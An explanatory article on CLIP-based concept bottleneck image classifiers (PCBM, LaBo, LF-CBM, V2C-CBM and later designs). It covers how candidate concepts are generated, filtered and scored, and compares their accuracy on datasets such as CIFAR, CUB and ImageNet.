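# Label-free and post-hoc concept bottleneck models built on CLIP: how they work and how accurate they are

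## What a concept bottleneck is and what CLIP adds to it

A concept bottleneck model classifies images in two stages. It first scores an image on a fixed list of named concepts, such as "a red head" or "four wheels", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The list is a bottleneck because the image can affect the prediction only through the scores. People build such models because they can read the scores. When the model misclassifies a photograph, a user can see which concepts caused the mistake, which an ordinary neural network does not allow.

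Early concept bottleneck models needed training images that people had labelled for every concept. Since 2022, several groups have replaced those labels with scores from CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021 that measures how well a phrase matches an image. In the names of these designs, "label-free" means that nobody has to label images for concepts, and "post-hoc" means that the bottleneck is added to an already trained network.

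### Features and the linear probe

An image-recognition network passes an image's pixels through many layers. The layer just before the output produces a list of numbers called the feature vector, usually several hundred or a few thousand entries long. The entries have no names, but images with similar content tend to get similar vectors, so the vectors for two photographs of cats are usually closer to each other than to the vector for a photograph of a truck. Nearly all of the training goes into the layers that produce these features. Researchers with a new classification task therefore often leave those layers unchanged and train a small model on top. A network used this way is called a frozen backbone.

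The simplest classifier to put on top is a linear probe. It learns one weight per feature for each class, scores each class by the weighted sum of the features, and predicts the class with the highest score. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to compare 66 networks on 27 datasets in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. They fitted a logistic regression to the features from just below each network's own classification layer, using held-out images to tune the penalty on large weights. Fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network for each dataset, usually gives higher accuracy, but they avoided it partly because it can make up for poor features and so hide them.

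A linear probe is the usual black-box baseline for concept bottlenecks. Both can use the same backbone and a linear classifier, but the probe has no concept layer, so a gap in accuracy between them mostly reflects the concepts rather than the quality of the features.

### The original model and the labels it needs

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its name and modern form. By 2009, some systems already recognised faces and animals by first predicting their attributes, but neural networks trained directly from pixels to classes overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the idea with a small change to an ordinary network. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a term to the training objective that pushes each unit towards the human label for its concept. Training therefore requires a class label and a label for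 each concept for every image, but at test time the model needs only the image.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages. In the independent version, the class stage learns from the human concept labels, so it is not trained on the concept stage's mistakes. In the sequential version, it learns from the concept stage's predictions. In the joint version, both stages learn together, and a number λ sets how much the concept labels count relative to the class labels. With λ near zero, the joint version becomes an ordinary network whose middle units need not correspond to their concepts. The later CLIP-based designs are all sequential in that they fix the concept scores first and then fit the class stage.

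A bottleneck also lets a user correct the model. One of the two test tasks was grading knee osteoarthritis from x-rays using ten clinical concepts. A radiologist who sees that an apparent bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite that one value, and the predicted grade changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept labels with true ones, and errors fell substantially in most versions of the model. The exception on the x-rays was a joint model with a very small λ, where correcting the concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, which suggests that a unit can be named after a concept without measuring it very well.

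The other task was to identify bird species, and it gives an idea of how much work the labels take. The dataset has 11,788 photographs and 312 yes-or-no attributes, which comes to about 3.7 million labels. Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and some would call a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of a species the same labels, and kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species. The resulting labels describe the species more than the individual photograph. Koh and colleagues name the need for annotated concepts as a drawback of their method, and most datasets have no such annotations.

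### How CLIP scores a phrase against an image

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that output vectors of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained them on 400 million images from the internet, using the text that already accompanied each image, so nobody had to label the images. Each training batch contains 32,768 image-text pairs. Training computes the similarity of every image to every text in the batch, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

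The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, that is, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and it doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. As an invented example, suppose the vectors have three entries instead of several hundred. A photograph of a cardinal gets the vector (3, 4, 0), the phrase "a red head" gets (4, 3, 0), and the phrase "four wheels" gets (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine of any two is their dot product divided by 25. The dot product of the photograph with "a red head" is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24, which gives a cosine of 0.96. With "four wheels" the dot product is 12 and the cosine is 0.48. CLIP scales every vector to length 1 beforehand, which makes the dot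 product equal to the cosine, and papers on CLIP use the two terms more or less interchangeably.

Radford and colleagues used these similarities to classify images without any training examples from the target dataset. They encoded a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" for each class and picked the class whose phrase was most similar to the image. They observe that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. CLIP can therefore compute usable weights for "dog" from the word, whereas a linear probe has to learn them from labelled photographs of dogs.

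CLIP can score images against a concept in the same way, which removes the need for concept labels. Koh's model needs labelled examples to learn what "a red head" looks like, whereas CLIP's text encoder turns the phrase into a vector that can be used to score any image. *CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with pictures of cats and cars and the concept "pointy-eared". Nobody had marked which pictures showed pointed ears, yet the CLIP scores formed two separate peaks, with cars scoring low and cats scoring high. Instead of K labels for every image, people need to supply only a list of K phrases, and a language model can write that list. "Label-free" refers only to the concepts. The training images still need class labels, because the second stage has to learn how concepts combine into classes.

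CLIP learns from matching whole images to whole captions, so its score measures how strongly an image is associated with a phrase, which is weaker than a judgement that the named thing is visible. The cats in the example might score high on "pointy-eared" because they have pointed ears or because the phrase tends to accompany pictures of cats, and the two humps would look much the same either way. Short phrases can also be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the examples of "boxer", which can mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and "crane", which appears in ImageNet as both a bird and a machine. They also found that CLIP, tested without training examples, was quite weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in tissue. A bottleneck that relies on CLIP for its scores is likely to inherit such weaknesses, and without concept labels the training data contains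 nothing that would reveal them.

### Notation and the main designs

Write f(x) for the feature vector that the frozen backbone f computes from an image x, and d for its width. There are K concepts. The concept layer g turns the d features into K concept scores. The final layer W_F is a matrix with one row per class and one column per concept, and the class scores are

W_F g(f(x)),

usually with a constant added for each class. A linear probe in the same notation is W f(x), with one column per feature. Readers who turn to the original papers should expect the letters to move around: Koh and colleagues use g for the whole path from image to concepts and f for the step from concepts to class.

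To continue the example, let g(f(x)) be (0.96, 0.48), and let the rows of W_F be (5, −2) for "cardinal" and (−1, 6) for "car". The score for "cardinal" is 4.80 − 0.96 = 3.84 and the score for "car" is −0.96 + 2.88 = 1.92, so the model predicts "cardinal". Such a model explains its prediction by listing the terms in the predicted class's score. Here, "a red head" added 4.80 and "four wheels" subtracted 0.96.

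In the CLIP-based designs, g is a linear function of f(x), and the residual path of PCBM-h, described below, adds another linear term. The complete model is therefore linear in the features, like the probe. In a pure bottleneck, however, the weights for each class must be a linear combination of K concept directions, whereas the probe's weights are unconstrained.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced the PCBM, which represents each concept as a vector in feature space and scores an image on that concept by projecting its features, f(x), onto the vector. The vectors can come from labelled example images, which need not belong to the training set, or from CLIP's text encoder. If they come from text, the backbone has to be CLIP's own image encoder, because a phrase vector is meaningful only in the space that the two encoders share. Yuksekgonul and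 colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma, and they used labelled images for skin lesions.

The hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a residual predictor, a second linear path from the features straight to the classes that supplies information the concepts miss. Koh and colleagues had already considered such a side channel and pointed out that if information about a concept can also reach the prediction by another route, a user can no longer isolate the concept's effect by changing its score.

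*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) proposed LaBo, which takes its concepts from sentences written by GPT-3, a large language model. Each concept's score is the dot product of CLIP's image and phrase vectors, so the scoring needs no further training. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen et al., 2023) introduced LF-CBM, which also gets its concepts from GPT-3 but trains a concept layer to reproduce CLIP's scores from the features of another network, so the backbone doesn't have to be CLIP.

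| Design | Authors and date | Source of concepts | Source of concept scores | Backbones allowed | Final layer | Path around the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Koh and colleagues, 2020 | Attributes from experts or from the dataset | Layer trained on human concept labels | Any, but not frozen | Linear for birds, small network for x-rays | None |
| PCBM | Yuksekgonul and colleagues, May 2022 | Annotated datasets, or ConceptNet (a public graph of everyday facts) | Projection onto concept vectors | Any with labelled example images; only CLIP with text | Sparse linear (most weights zero) | None |
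| PCBM-h | Yuksekgonul and colleagues, May 2022 | As PCBM | As PCBM | As PCBM | As PCBM, then held fixed | Linear residual predictor |
| LaBo | Yang and colleagues, November 2022 | GPT-3 sentences, cut into phrases and then selected | CLIP dot product, nothing learned | CLIP | Linear, weights normalised by a softmax | None |
| LF-CBM | Oikarinen and colleagues, April 2023 | GPT-3 lists, then filtered | Layer trained to match CLIP's scores | Any | Sparse linear | None |

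"CLIP" in the backbone column can mean any of several networks. Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional networks (ResNets) and three vision transformers, which differ considerably in size and feature quality, so two bottlenecks built on "CLIP" may have different backbones. The probe and the bottleneck also sometimes receive slightly different inputs. Yang and colleagues follow the CLIP paper and give the probe the image features from before the last projection into the shared space, but they compute concept scores from the vector after that projection.

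Because the backbone stays frozen, all of these designs train quickly once the features have been computed. Oikarinen and colleagues report that a full run takes between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics card, most of it spent computing the backbone's features and CLIP's outputs once for every training image. Yang and colleagues fit only the final layer, and one pass over all of ImageNet took them less than a minute.

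### The datasets

Most of the published comparisons use some of the following image collections.

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 60,000 low-resolution pictures of everyday objects and animals, sorted into 10 and 100 classes.
- CUB is the bird dataset from Koh's experiments: 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about half of them for training.
- Places365 has well over a million photographs of scenes, such as mountains, in 365 classes.
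- ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes of objects and animals, plus 50,000 validation images on which researchers usually report accuracy.
- HAM10000 has about 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues classify HAM10000 lesions as benign or malignant, while Yang and colleagues classify them into seven types, so their results on this dataset are not comparable. CUB is the only one of these datasets with concept labels for its images. Oikarinen and colleagues used neither these labels nor the attribute names, to test whether their method works without them.

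## Where the candidate concepts come from

A concept bottleneck starts from a list of phrases, which limits the concepts the rest of the model can use. If the list omits the markings that distinguish two bird species, the model may not be able to tell them apart unless it has some other way to do so. The first CLIP-based designs took their lists from labelled datasets, a public database of everyday facts, or GPT-3. Some later designs start from images instead.

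### Labelled datasets and ConceptNet

A PCBM can take its concepts from a dataset of images that people have already labelled. For CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from BRODEN, an image collection with labels for objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). They used the same concepts for COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes in which the model had to recognise 20 kinds of object. For birds, they used the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues had kept. For skin lesions, they used eight features from a separate dermatology dataset, including blue-whitish veils and regression structures.

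With the eight dermatology concepts, the PCBM nearly matched the original network on HAM10000, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 170 general concepts from BRODEN, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52.0%, against 70.1% for the original network. The tasks partly explain the difference, because a linear model needs only one direction in feature space to separate benign from malignant but many more to separate 100 classes. The dermatology concepts also came from features that doctors already associate with malignancy, whereas nobody had chosen the BRODEN concepts for CIFAR-100's classes.

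Where no suitable concept bank exists, Yuksekgonul and colleagues look up each class name in the ConceptNet graph and collect every term connected to it by one of five relations (hasA, isA, partOf, HasProperty and MadeOf). For example, a cat has whiskers, four legs and sharp claws, a bumper is part of a truck, and a dog is a canine. Pooling the terms over all classes gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff.

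With the ConceptNet list, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52.0% to 60.0%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of concepts, because the list was also three times as long and the concept vectors came from text instead of example images.

### Asking GPT-3

For LF-CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues give GPT-3 three prompts for each class, asking for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses, meaning broader categories such as "animal". Each prompt begins with two worked examples, which stay the same for every dataset. For the features prompt, these are a goldfish ("bright orange color", "a small mouth", "orange fins") and a beer glass ("a sturdy base", "a handle"). GPT-3 follows the same format for the new class, which is probably the main reason LF-CBM's concepts are short noun phrases. Because the output varies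 from run to run, the researchers run every prompt twice and pool the answers. This gave 177 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 9,087 for ImageNet before filtering.

The question about surroundings brings in concepts that are not properties of the object. The CIFAR-10 list includes "a gas station" and "the sea", which presumably came from this question. A model with such a list can recognise a ship partly by the water around it, which doesn't help when the ship is in dry dock. For birds, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the features question. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a variant of this recipe for some of its datasets, with a simpler prompt, the newer model GPT-4o, and some pruning by hand to remove background concepts and others unsuited to the task.

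LaBo collects far more text, with 500 GPT-3 sentences per class. Yang and colleagues use five templates to ask GPT-3 what each class looks like and to describe its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. For a dataset of human actions, they replace three of the templates with questions about how a person performs the action. Generation took about five minutes and 20 cents per class, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would cost around $200 and take three and a half days if run one after another.

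The sentences are too long to serve as concepts, so a second language model, T5, extracts short phrases from them. Yang and colleagues wrote out the correct phrases for 500 sentences, 100 from each of five datasets, and fine-tuned T5 on these pairs. For a sentence about the Boeing 737-400, the phrases were "long and slender fuselage", "tapered wings" and "small tail". The fine-tuned model then extracts phrases from the remaining sentences.

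Both recipes give GPT-3 only the class name, without pictures, so it can describe the wrong thing when the name is ambiguous. "Bishop of Llandaff" is a dahlia, but GPT-3 wrote about a bishop until Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompt. They report that such additions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### Short phrases and long clauses

The table shows typical concepts from the sources so far, with one column for the class they describe.

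| Source | Class | Sample concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Cat | "whiskers"; "four legs"; "sharp claws" |
| GPT-3 lists (LF-CBM) | Scuba diver | "a wet suit"; "flippers"; "a diving tank" |
| GPT-3 sentences, split (LaBo) | Badger | "short legs and long body make it an excellent digger"; "black-and-white striped fur"; "coat is very shaggy" |

A short noun phrase usually names one thing, which makes its score easy to interpret. The first badger concept combines two body proportions with a claim about digging, but CLIP gives the whole phrase a single score. A user cannot tell whether a high score comes from the legs, the body or something else associated with badgers. Longer phrases can, however, separate similar classes that share all the simple attributes. For example, far fewer animals have black-and-white striped fur than have fur.

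Longer text also leaves more room for facts that no photograph could show. LaBo's highest-weighted concepts for the water buffalo include "heaviest living species of bovid", and those for the Barberton daisy include the city the flower is named after. Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the five highest-weighted concepts for each of 20 classes per dataset. On average across 11 datasets, the workers marked 4.8% of these concepts as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know.

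Shorter phrases do not always prevent this. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists unsuitable bird concepts that passed the filters of several published models. LF-CBM's list contained "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", and LaBo's contained "song is a trill". The prompt wording may explain some of LF-CBM's sound concepts, since Oikarinen and colleagues ask for features that help to recognise a bird, and birdwatchers do recognise birds by their song. LaBo's templates are about appearance, however, so their wording does not explain its sound concept.

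### How much the source affects accuracy

Oikarinen and colleagues tested their GPT-3 lists against ConceptNet by building LF-CBM from each, with the same filters and training.

| Dataset | GPT-3 | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 86.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 63.62% |
| CUB | 74.31% | 2.19% |
| Places365 | 43.68% | 42.49% |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 71.52% |

The result on birds is close to useless, since guessing among 200 species would yield 0.5%. ConceptNet works well mainly for common single words, so Oikarinen and colleagues split longer names and looked up each part. For example, "great white shark" became "great", "white" and "shark". This seems to work well enough on ImageNet, where many names contain an ordinary noun, but it fails on a name like "Groove billed Ani". Even a familiar word helps little if many species share it. The Tennessee warbler and the Kentucky warbler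 would get identical concepts from "warbler" and differ only in any concepts ConceptNet has for "Tennessee" and "Kentucky".

I would read the collapse on CUB as a failure of coverage.

 On the other four datasets, where both sources had something to offer, GPT-3's advantage was between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew LaBo's ImageNet concepts from other texts. With one training image per class, GPT-3's sentences gave 51.1% accuracy, Wikipedia 48.8% and definitions from the dictionary WordNet 49.4%. With all the training images, all three gave about 84%, within 0.15 points of each other. Similarly, using concepts from the smallest GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by eight points at one image per class but made no measurable difference with the full training set.

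With enough labelled images, the final layer can reach similar accuracy from quite different concept lists, so accuracy is a poor test of a list's quality. Crowdworkers rated the GPT-3 concepts as better descriptions of ImageNet classes than the Wikipedia and WordNet concepts, but accuracy with the full training data does not reflect this difference.

### Generating the list twice

GPT-3's answers are partly random, so Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concept list a second time. The new list had 4,380 concepts after filtering, compared with 4,523 in the original, and the resulting model reached 71.89% accuracy, compared with 71.95%. Accuracy varied by about as much between repeated training runs on the original list, so the new list made no clear difference.

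The explanations changed more. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two models on two random photographs and found that the concepts behind a decision, and their weights, could be quite different. For one photograph, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important in both models but contributed different amounts. Each explanation may accurately describe its own model, but it also depends partly on GPT-3's random sampling. Two photographs are too few to show how large that dependence usually is.

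Newer language models have not removed the variation. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), which applies concept bottlenecks to video, prompted GPT-5 five times, each time for a distinct set of concepts, and trained a model on each set. The choice of set affected test accuracy only moderately.

### Taking concepts from images

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still starts with concept lists from the same version of GPT-3 that LaBo and LF-CBM used. Other recent work replaces the language model or checks its suggestions against images.

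He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *V2C-CBM*, dispense with it entirely. They start from the most common English words, keep the nouns and adjectives, and combine them into phrases such as "white bear". Some longer phrases add a relation such as "made of" or "has a". They drop any phrase that contains a class name and then narrow the list with images:

1. They sample 200,000 images from ImageNet's training set and ignore the labels. For each class in the new task, they keep the images that CLIP finds most similar to the class name.
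2. For each of these images, including randomly cropped and rotated copies, they find the five closest phrases in CLIP's shared space. The 500 most frequent phrases per class form the vocabulary.
3. They convert each labelled training image into its nearest phrases from the vocabulary. This step is the "vision-to-concept tokenizer" of the title. The phrases that turn up most often for a class become its concepts.

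The tokenizer measures closeness by Euclidean distance. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so the nearest phrase is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. CLIP therefore both selects the concepts and scores them. This favours phrases that CLIP can match to images, but it does not correct CLIP's mistakes.

For the ImageNet class "ice bear", the top three concepts are "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". LaBo's concepts include "very important bear" and a clause about keeping the bear warm in its icy habitat. The first three are shorter and more visual, but two have weaknesses. "White bear" is almost a synonym for the class, and a search for the exact class name will not catch it. "White enclosure" describes the bear's surroundings.

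He and colleagues report that V2C-CBM averages 85.6% accuracy across their datasets with all training images, against 85.2% for LaBo. With one image per class, V2C-CBM averages 57.8% and LaBo 63.0%. If a single photograph hides a bird's black head, the tokenizer is unlikely to produce that concept, whereas GPT-3 can supply it from text.

He and colleagues also removed every food word from the vocabulary and trained the model to recognise 101 dishes. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.7% with one training image per class, but only from 92.8% to 86.3% with all the training images. A model can therefore classify most dishes correctly from concepts unrelated to food.

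*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also found that a general word list worked well. It compared a predefined general list with an LLM-generated one on four backbones, and the general list gave accuracy 2.3 to 2.9 points higher on each. The paper attributes the difference to spurious correlations and hallucinated associations in the generated lists. This result doesn't fit well with the small differences that Oikarinen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found, but the models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

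A less drastic change is to keep the language model but also use images to choose the concepts. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) uses LLaVA, an open model that accepts images and text, and tests prompts with the class name alone, with one example image per class, and with every image. LLaVA's concepts performed about as well as a list from GPT. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a language-model agent revises the list in rounds. It removes concepts that contribute little to any class or that respond to the same images as another concept, and adds new ones for classes left with none. After four rounds on CIFAR-10, nine concepts remained. Some of the discarded concepts suited the class name, but either they did not appear in the dataset's images or CLIP failed to detect them.

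A method can also find the concepts first and name them afterwards. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each input from a small number of active units, on CLIP's image features. Each unit is a candidate concept. A multimodal language model names it from the images that activate it most, and a language model then scores the candidates, with instructions to favour visible, distinctive concepts and score background cues lower. The backbone certainly responds to something in each of these concepts, but the name may be wrong, whereas a GPT-3 list gives definite phrases for things the backbone may be unable to detect.

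*AnyBottle* (2026) also names its concepts automatically. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, it named one concept after a petrol-pump nozzle and a car's fuel inlet, but the concept also responded to several images with handle-like parts that more plausibly belong to chainsaws. The paper recommends that people review the names before anyone deploys such a model, which is more practical when the list of concepts is short.

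*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses no list of candidate concepts. A multimodal model writes a caption for each image, and a text classifier learns to predict the class from the caption alone, so no image features can bypass the text. The concepts are then found by analysing the trained classifier. However, a caption can name the object, so this design needs its own safeguard against circular explanations, such as that a picture shows a cat because its caption mentions one.

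## Removing unsuitable concepts with fixed rules

GPT-3's raw concept lists contain duplicates, class names and things that never appear in the dataset's photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues clean the lists for LF-CBM with five fixed rules, which they call filters. Four run before any training, and the last needs a trained concept layer.

### The five filters

1. They delete any concept longer than 30 characters, so that the concepts stay simple and easy to display.
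2. They delete any concept whose text similarity to a class name is above 0.85, to prevent circular explanations.
3. If a concept's text similarity to one already on the list is above 0.9, they drop the newcomer. Duplicates waste computation and make explanations confusing.
4. For each concept, they average CLIP's five highest scores on the training images and delete the concept if the average is below a cut-off. The aim is to remove things that do not occur in the dataset, because the concept layer is unlikely to learn them correctly.
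5. After training the concept layer to reproduce CLIP's scores, they compare its output with those scores on validation images. They delete any concept for which the similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, is under 0.45.

The rules for class names and duplicates measure text similarity with two encoders, the text encoder of a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) and all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence encoder. Oikarinen and colleagues use each encoder to compute the cosine similarity between two phrases, then combine the two cosines into one score. They describe this score as a mixture of visual and textual similarity, since CLIP learned from captioned images and all-mpnet-base-v2 learned from text alone.

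The cut-off for CLIP's response is the only threshold that changes with the dataset. It is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. Real CLIP scores are much lower than the 0.96 in the invented cardinal example, so a top-five average of 0.28 is enough to keep a concept. The CIFAR cut-off is lower because CLIP responds less strongly to CIFAR's low-resolution images. Larger datasets also tend to give higher top-five averages, probably because the five best matches among a million images are closer than the five best among 50,000.

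Oikarinen and colleagues chose the thresholds mainly by trial and error, looking for values that gave the most useful explanations. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reuses all five rules but raises the length limit to 40 characters because descriptions of medical images are longer.

### From 177 concepts to 142 on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), so its list is short enough to follow through every step.

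| Rule | Concepts left | Examples of what it removes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 177 | |
| Length | 174 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)"; "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" |
| Class names | 164 | "a cat"; "a plane"; "cars"; "vehicle"; "animal"; "truck driver" |
| Duplicates | 154 | "4 wheels"; "a gasoline station"; "the ocean"; "a large boxy body" |
| CLIP response | 147 | "legs"; "long legs"; "passengers"; "a mechanic"; "several seats inside" |
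| Reproduction by the concept layer | 142 | "a bed"; "a coffee mug"; "a house"; "a wheel" |

Many of these removals are clearly right. For example, "4 wheels" and "four wheels" are the same concept, and "a cat" explains nothing about the class "cat".

Other deletions are doubtful. The class-name rule deletes "animal" for being too close to "dog", although six of the ten classes are animals and the word does not identify any one of them. One of the three GPT-3 prompts is used to generate such broader categories. The duplicate rule keeps "a large body" and removes both "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" because each is too similar to it. The first presumably describes a truck and the second a horse, so the rule removes the details that distinguish the two classes.

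The CLIP-response rule is meant to remove concepts that are absent from the dataset, but it also removed "legs" from the CIFAR-10 concepts because CLIP's scores for it were too low, even though thousands of the pictures show animals with legs. Its removal of "passengers" is defensible because, although airplanes and ships carry them, nobody could see them in a picture 32 pixels wide. The rule kept "a bed" and "a coffee mug", which were removed only by the check on the trained layer. That check also removed "a wheel" but kept "four wheels", which became one of the most important concepts for automobiles.

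The length rule can also remove good concepts. GPT-3's first answer for the ImageNet class "scuba diver" was "a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus". The rule removes it for being too long, at 53 characters, although it is probably the best single description of a scuba diver on the list.

The main text of the LF-CBM paper gives 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, rather than the 142 in the walk-through. The difference is probably due to GPT-3's randomness, because the walk-through starts from a newly generated list.

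### Accuracy with and without the filters

To see what each rule contributes, Oikarinen and colleagues switched them off one at a time and retrained the model.

| Filters used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| All but length | 86.55% | 146 | 71.88% | 5,347 |
| All but class names | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |
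| All but duplicates | 86.42% | 151 | 70.90% | 6,515 |
| All but CLIP response | 86.41% | 147 | 71.92% | 4,478 |
| All but reproduction | 86.33% | 147 | 71.88% | 4,462 |
| None | 86.56% | 177 | Not trained | 9,087 |

On CIFAR-10, every model with fewer filters was slightly more accurate than the one with all five. Oikarinen and colleagues had expected filtering to reduce accuracy slightly, because a model with more concepts is generally more powerful. The final layer can also give a useless concept a weight of zero, so leaving one on the list does little harm. Allowing class names as concepts again produced the largest gain, about half a point, which is well above the 0.06-point standard deviation between training runs that the researchers report for their main CIFAR-10 model.

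On ImageNet, accuracy stayed within 0.05 points except when the duplicate rule was off. Oikarinen and colleagues could not make the model without that rule as sparse as the others, and they suspect the optimiser found a worse solution with so many concepts.

Without any filters, the ImageNet model did not fit in memory. LF-CBM needs a CLIP score for every pair of training image and concept, which comes to about 11.6 billion numbers for 9,087 concepts and 5.6 billion for 4,380. The list would be 2,135 concepts longer without the duplicate rule and 967 longer without the length rule, while the two rules that use the images each account for fewer than 100.

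The filters are also meant to make the model readable, as the class "automobile" shows. Without filters, its three largest weights belong to "cars", "car" and "a car", which all name the class itself. "A bed" also has a small positive weight. With the filters, the largest weights belong to "four wheels" and "a steering wheel", which are much more informative. These concepts may still not describe what the model detects, since a steering wheel is hardly visible in a tiny photograph taken from outside the car.

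Anyone who tuned the filters for accuracy would therefore switch them off and get a worse explanation. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and separately with terms from Roman law, and linear concept bottlenecks still reached over 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Given this result, it is not surprising that removing "the ocean" from a sensible list makes no measurable difference to accuracy.

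### Removing class names by string match

LaBo finds the class names to remove by matching words rather than comparing vectors. Yang and colleagues use two rules to check every concept against all the class names in the dataset.

One rule replaces any class name in a concept with a general word for the dataset's subject. "Leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow", which removes the name but keeps the visual information. Another rule deletes a concept if it contains all the words of a multi-word class name in a different order or with other words between them. It deletes "a cake made of carrot", for example, because "carrot cake" is a class.

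The replacement can also damage a harmless phrase. One of the top concepts for the ImageNet class "hammer" is "great tool for pounding object". GPT-3 seems to have written about pounding nails, since "nail" is an ImageNet class and "object" is the general word that Yang and colleagues use for ImageNet.

They also measured the cost of removing the names, using 16 training images per class and a smaller CLIP backbone than their usual one.

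| Dataset | Names removed | Names kept |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.29% | 37.53% |
| Food | 76.04% | 77.83% |
| Flowers | 92.37% | 93.18% |
| Textures | 64.78% | 65.37% |
| Human actions | 80.07% | 80.10% |

Keeping the class names improved accuracy on all five datasets, but by less than two points each time. Removing them therefore loses little accuracy and keeps the explanations from repeating the answer.

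Later designs differ in how they treat class names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by discarding every concept that matches a class name, ignoring case, and then removing near-duplicates with LF-CBM's threshold of 0.9, measured with CLIP's text encoder alone. Discarding is stricter than replacing, and unless the search respects word boundaries, the class "ant" would also eliminate "antlers". *CEIR* (2023) borrows from LF-CBM's filters but keeps concepts related to the classes and tags them with the class label. It is designed to learn a general representation of images, for which a concept that names the class is useful, although the same concept would make a classifier's explanations circular.

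### Synonyms, near-names and other survivors

String matching does not catch synonyms. It would keep "a car" as a concept for "automobile", whereas LF-CBM removes this concept by comparing vectors. String matching also misses partial and scientific names. In LaBo, the top three concepts for the water lily include "lily pads float", which contains only half of the class name, and "member of the nymphaeaceae family", which gives the plant's botanical family. One of the top three concepts for the tiger lily is its Latin name.

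Such leaks also appear to affect accuracy. Yang and colleagues took the highest-weighted concept for each ImageNet class and plotted its CLIP text vector alongside those of the class names. Concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia overlapped with the class names more than GPT-3's did, although all three sources were preprocessed the same way. Yang and colleagues think this explains why the human-written texts often gave higher accuracy. With four images per class, for example, WordNet reached 64.1% and GPT-3 62.9%. Even after the class name is removed from a concept's text, the concept can evidently have nearly the same vector as the name, and CLIP uses that vector for scoring.

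The threshold of 0.85 also lets some unsuitable concepts through. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a photograph of a hamper that their ImageNet model mistook for a shopping basket. The five most active concepts included "a basket", which is half of the name "shopping basket", and "a laundry basket", which nearly defines a hamper. In another example, a version of the model without a sparse final layer labels a toy poodle "Miniature Poodle", and "a poodle" is among the ten concepts that contribute most. The concept is correct, but it cannot explain why the model chose one kind of poodle over the other.

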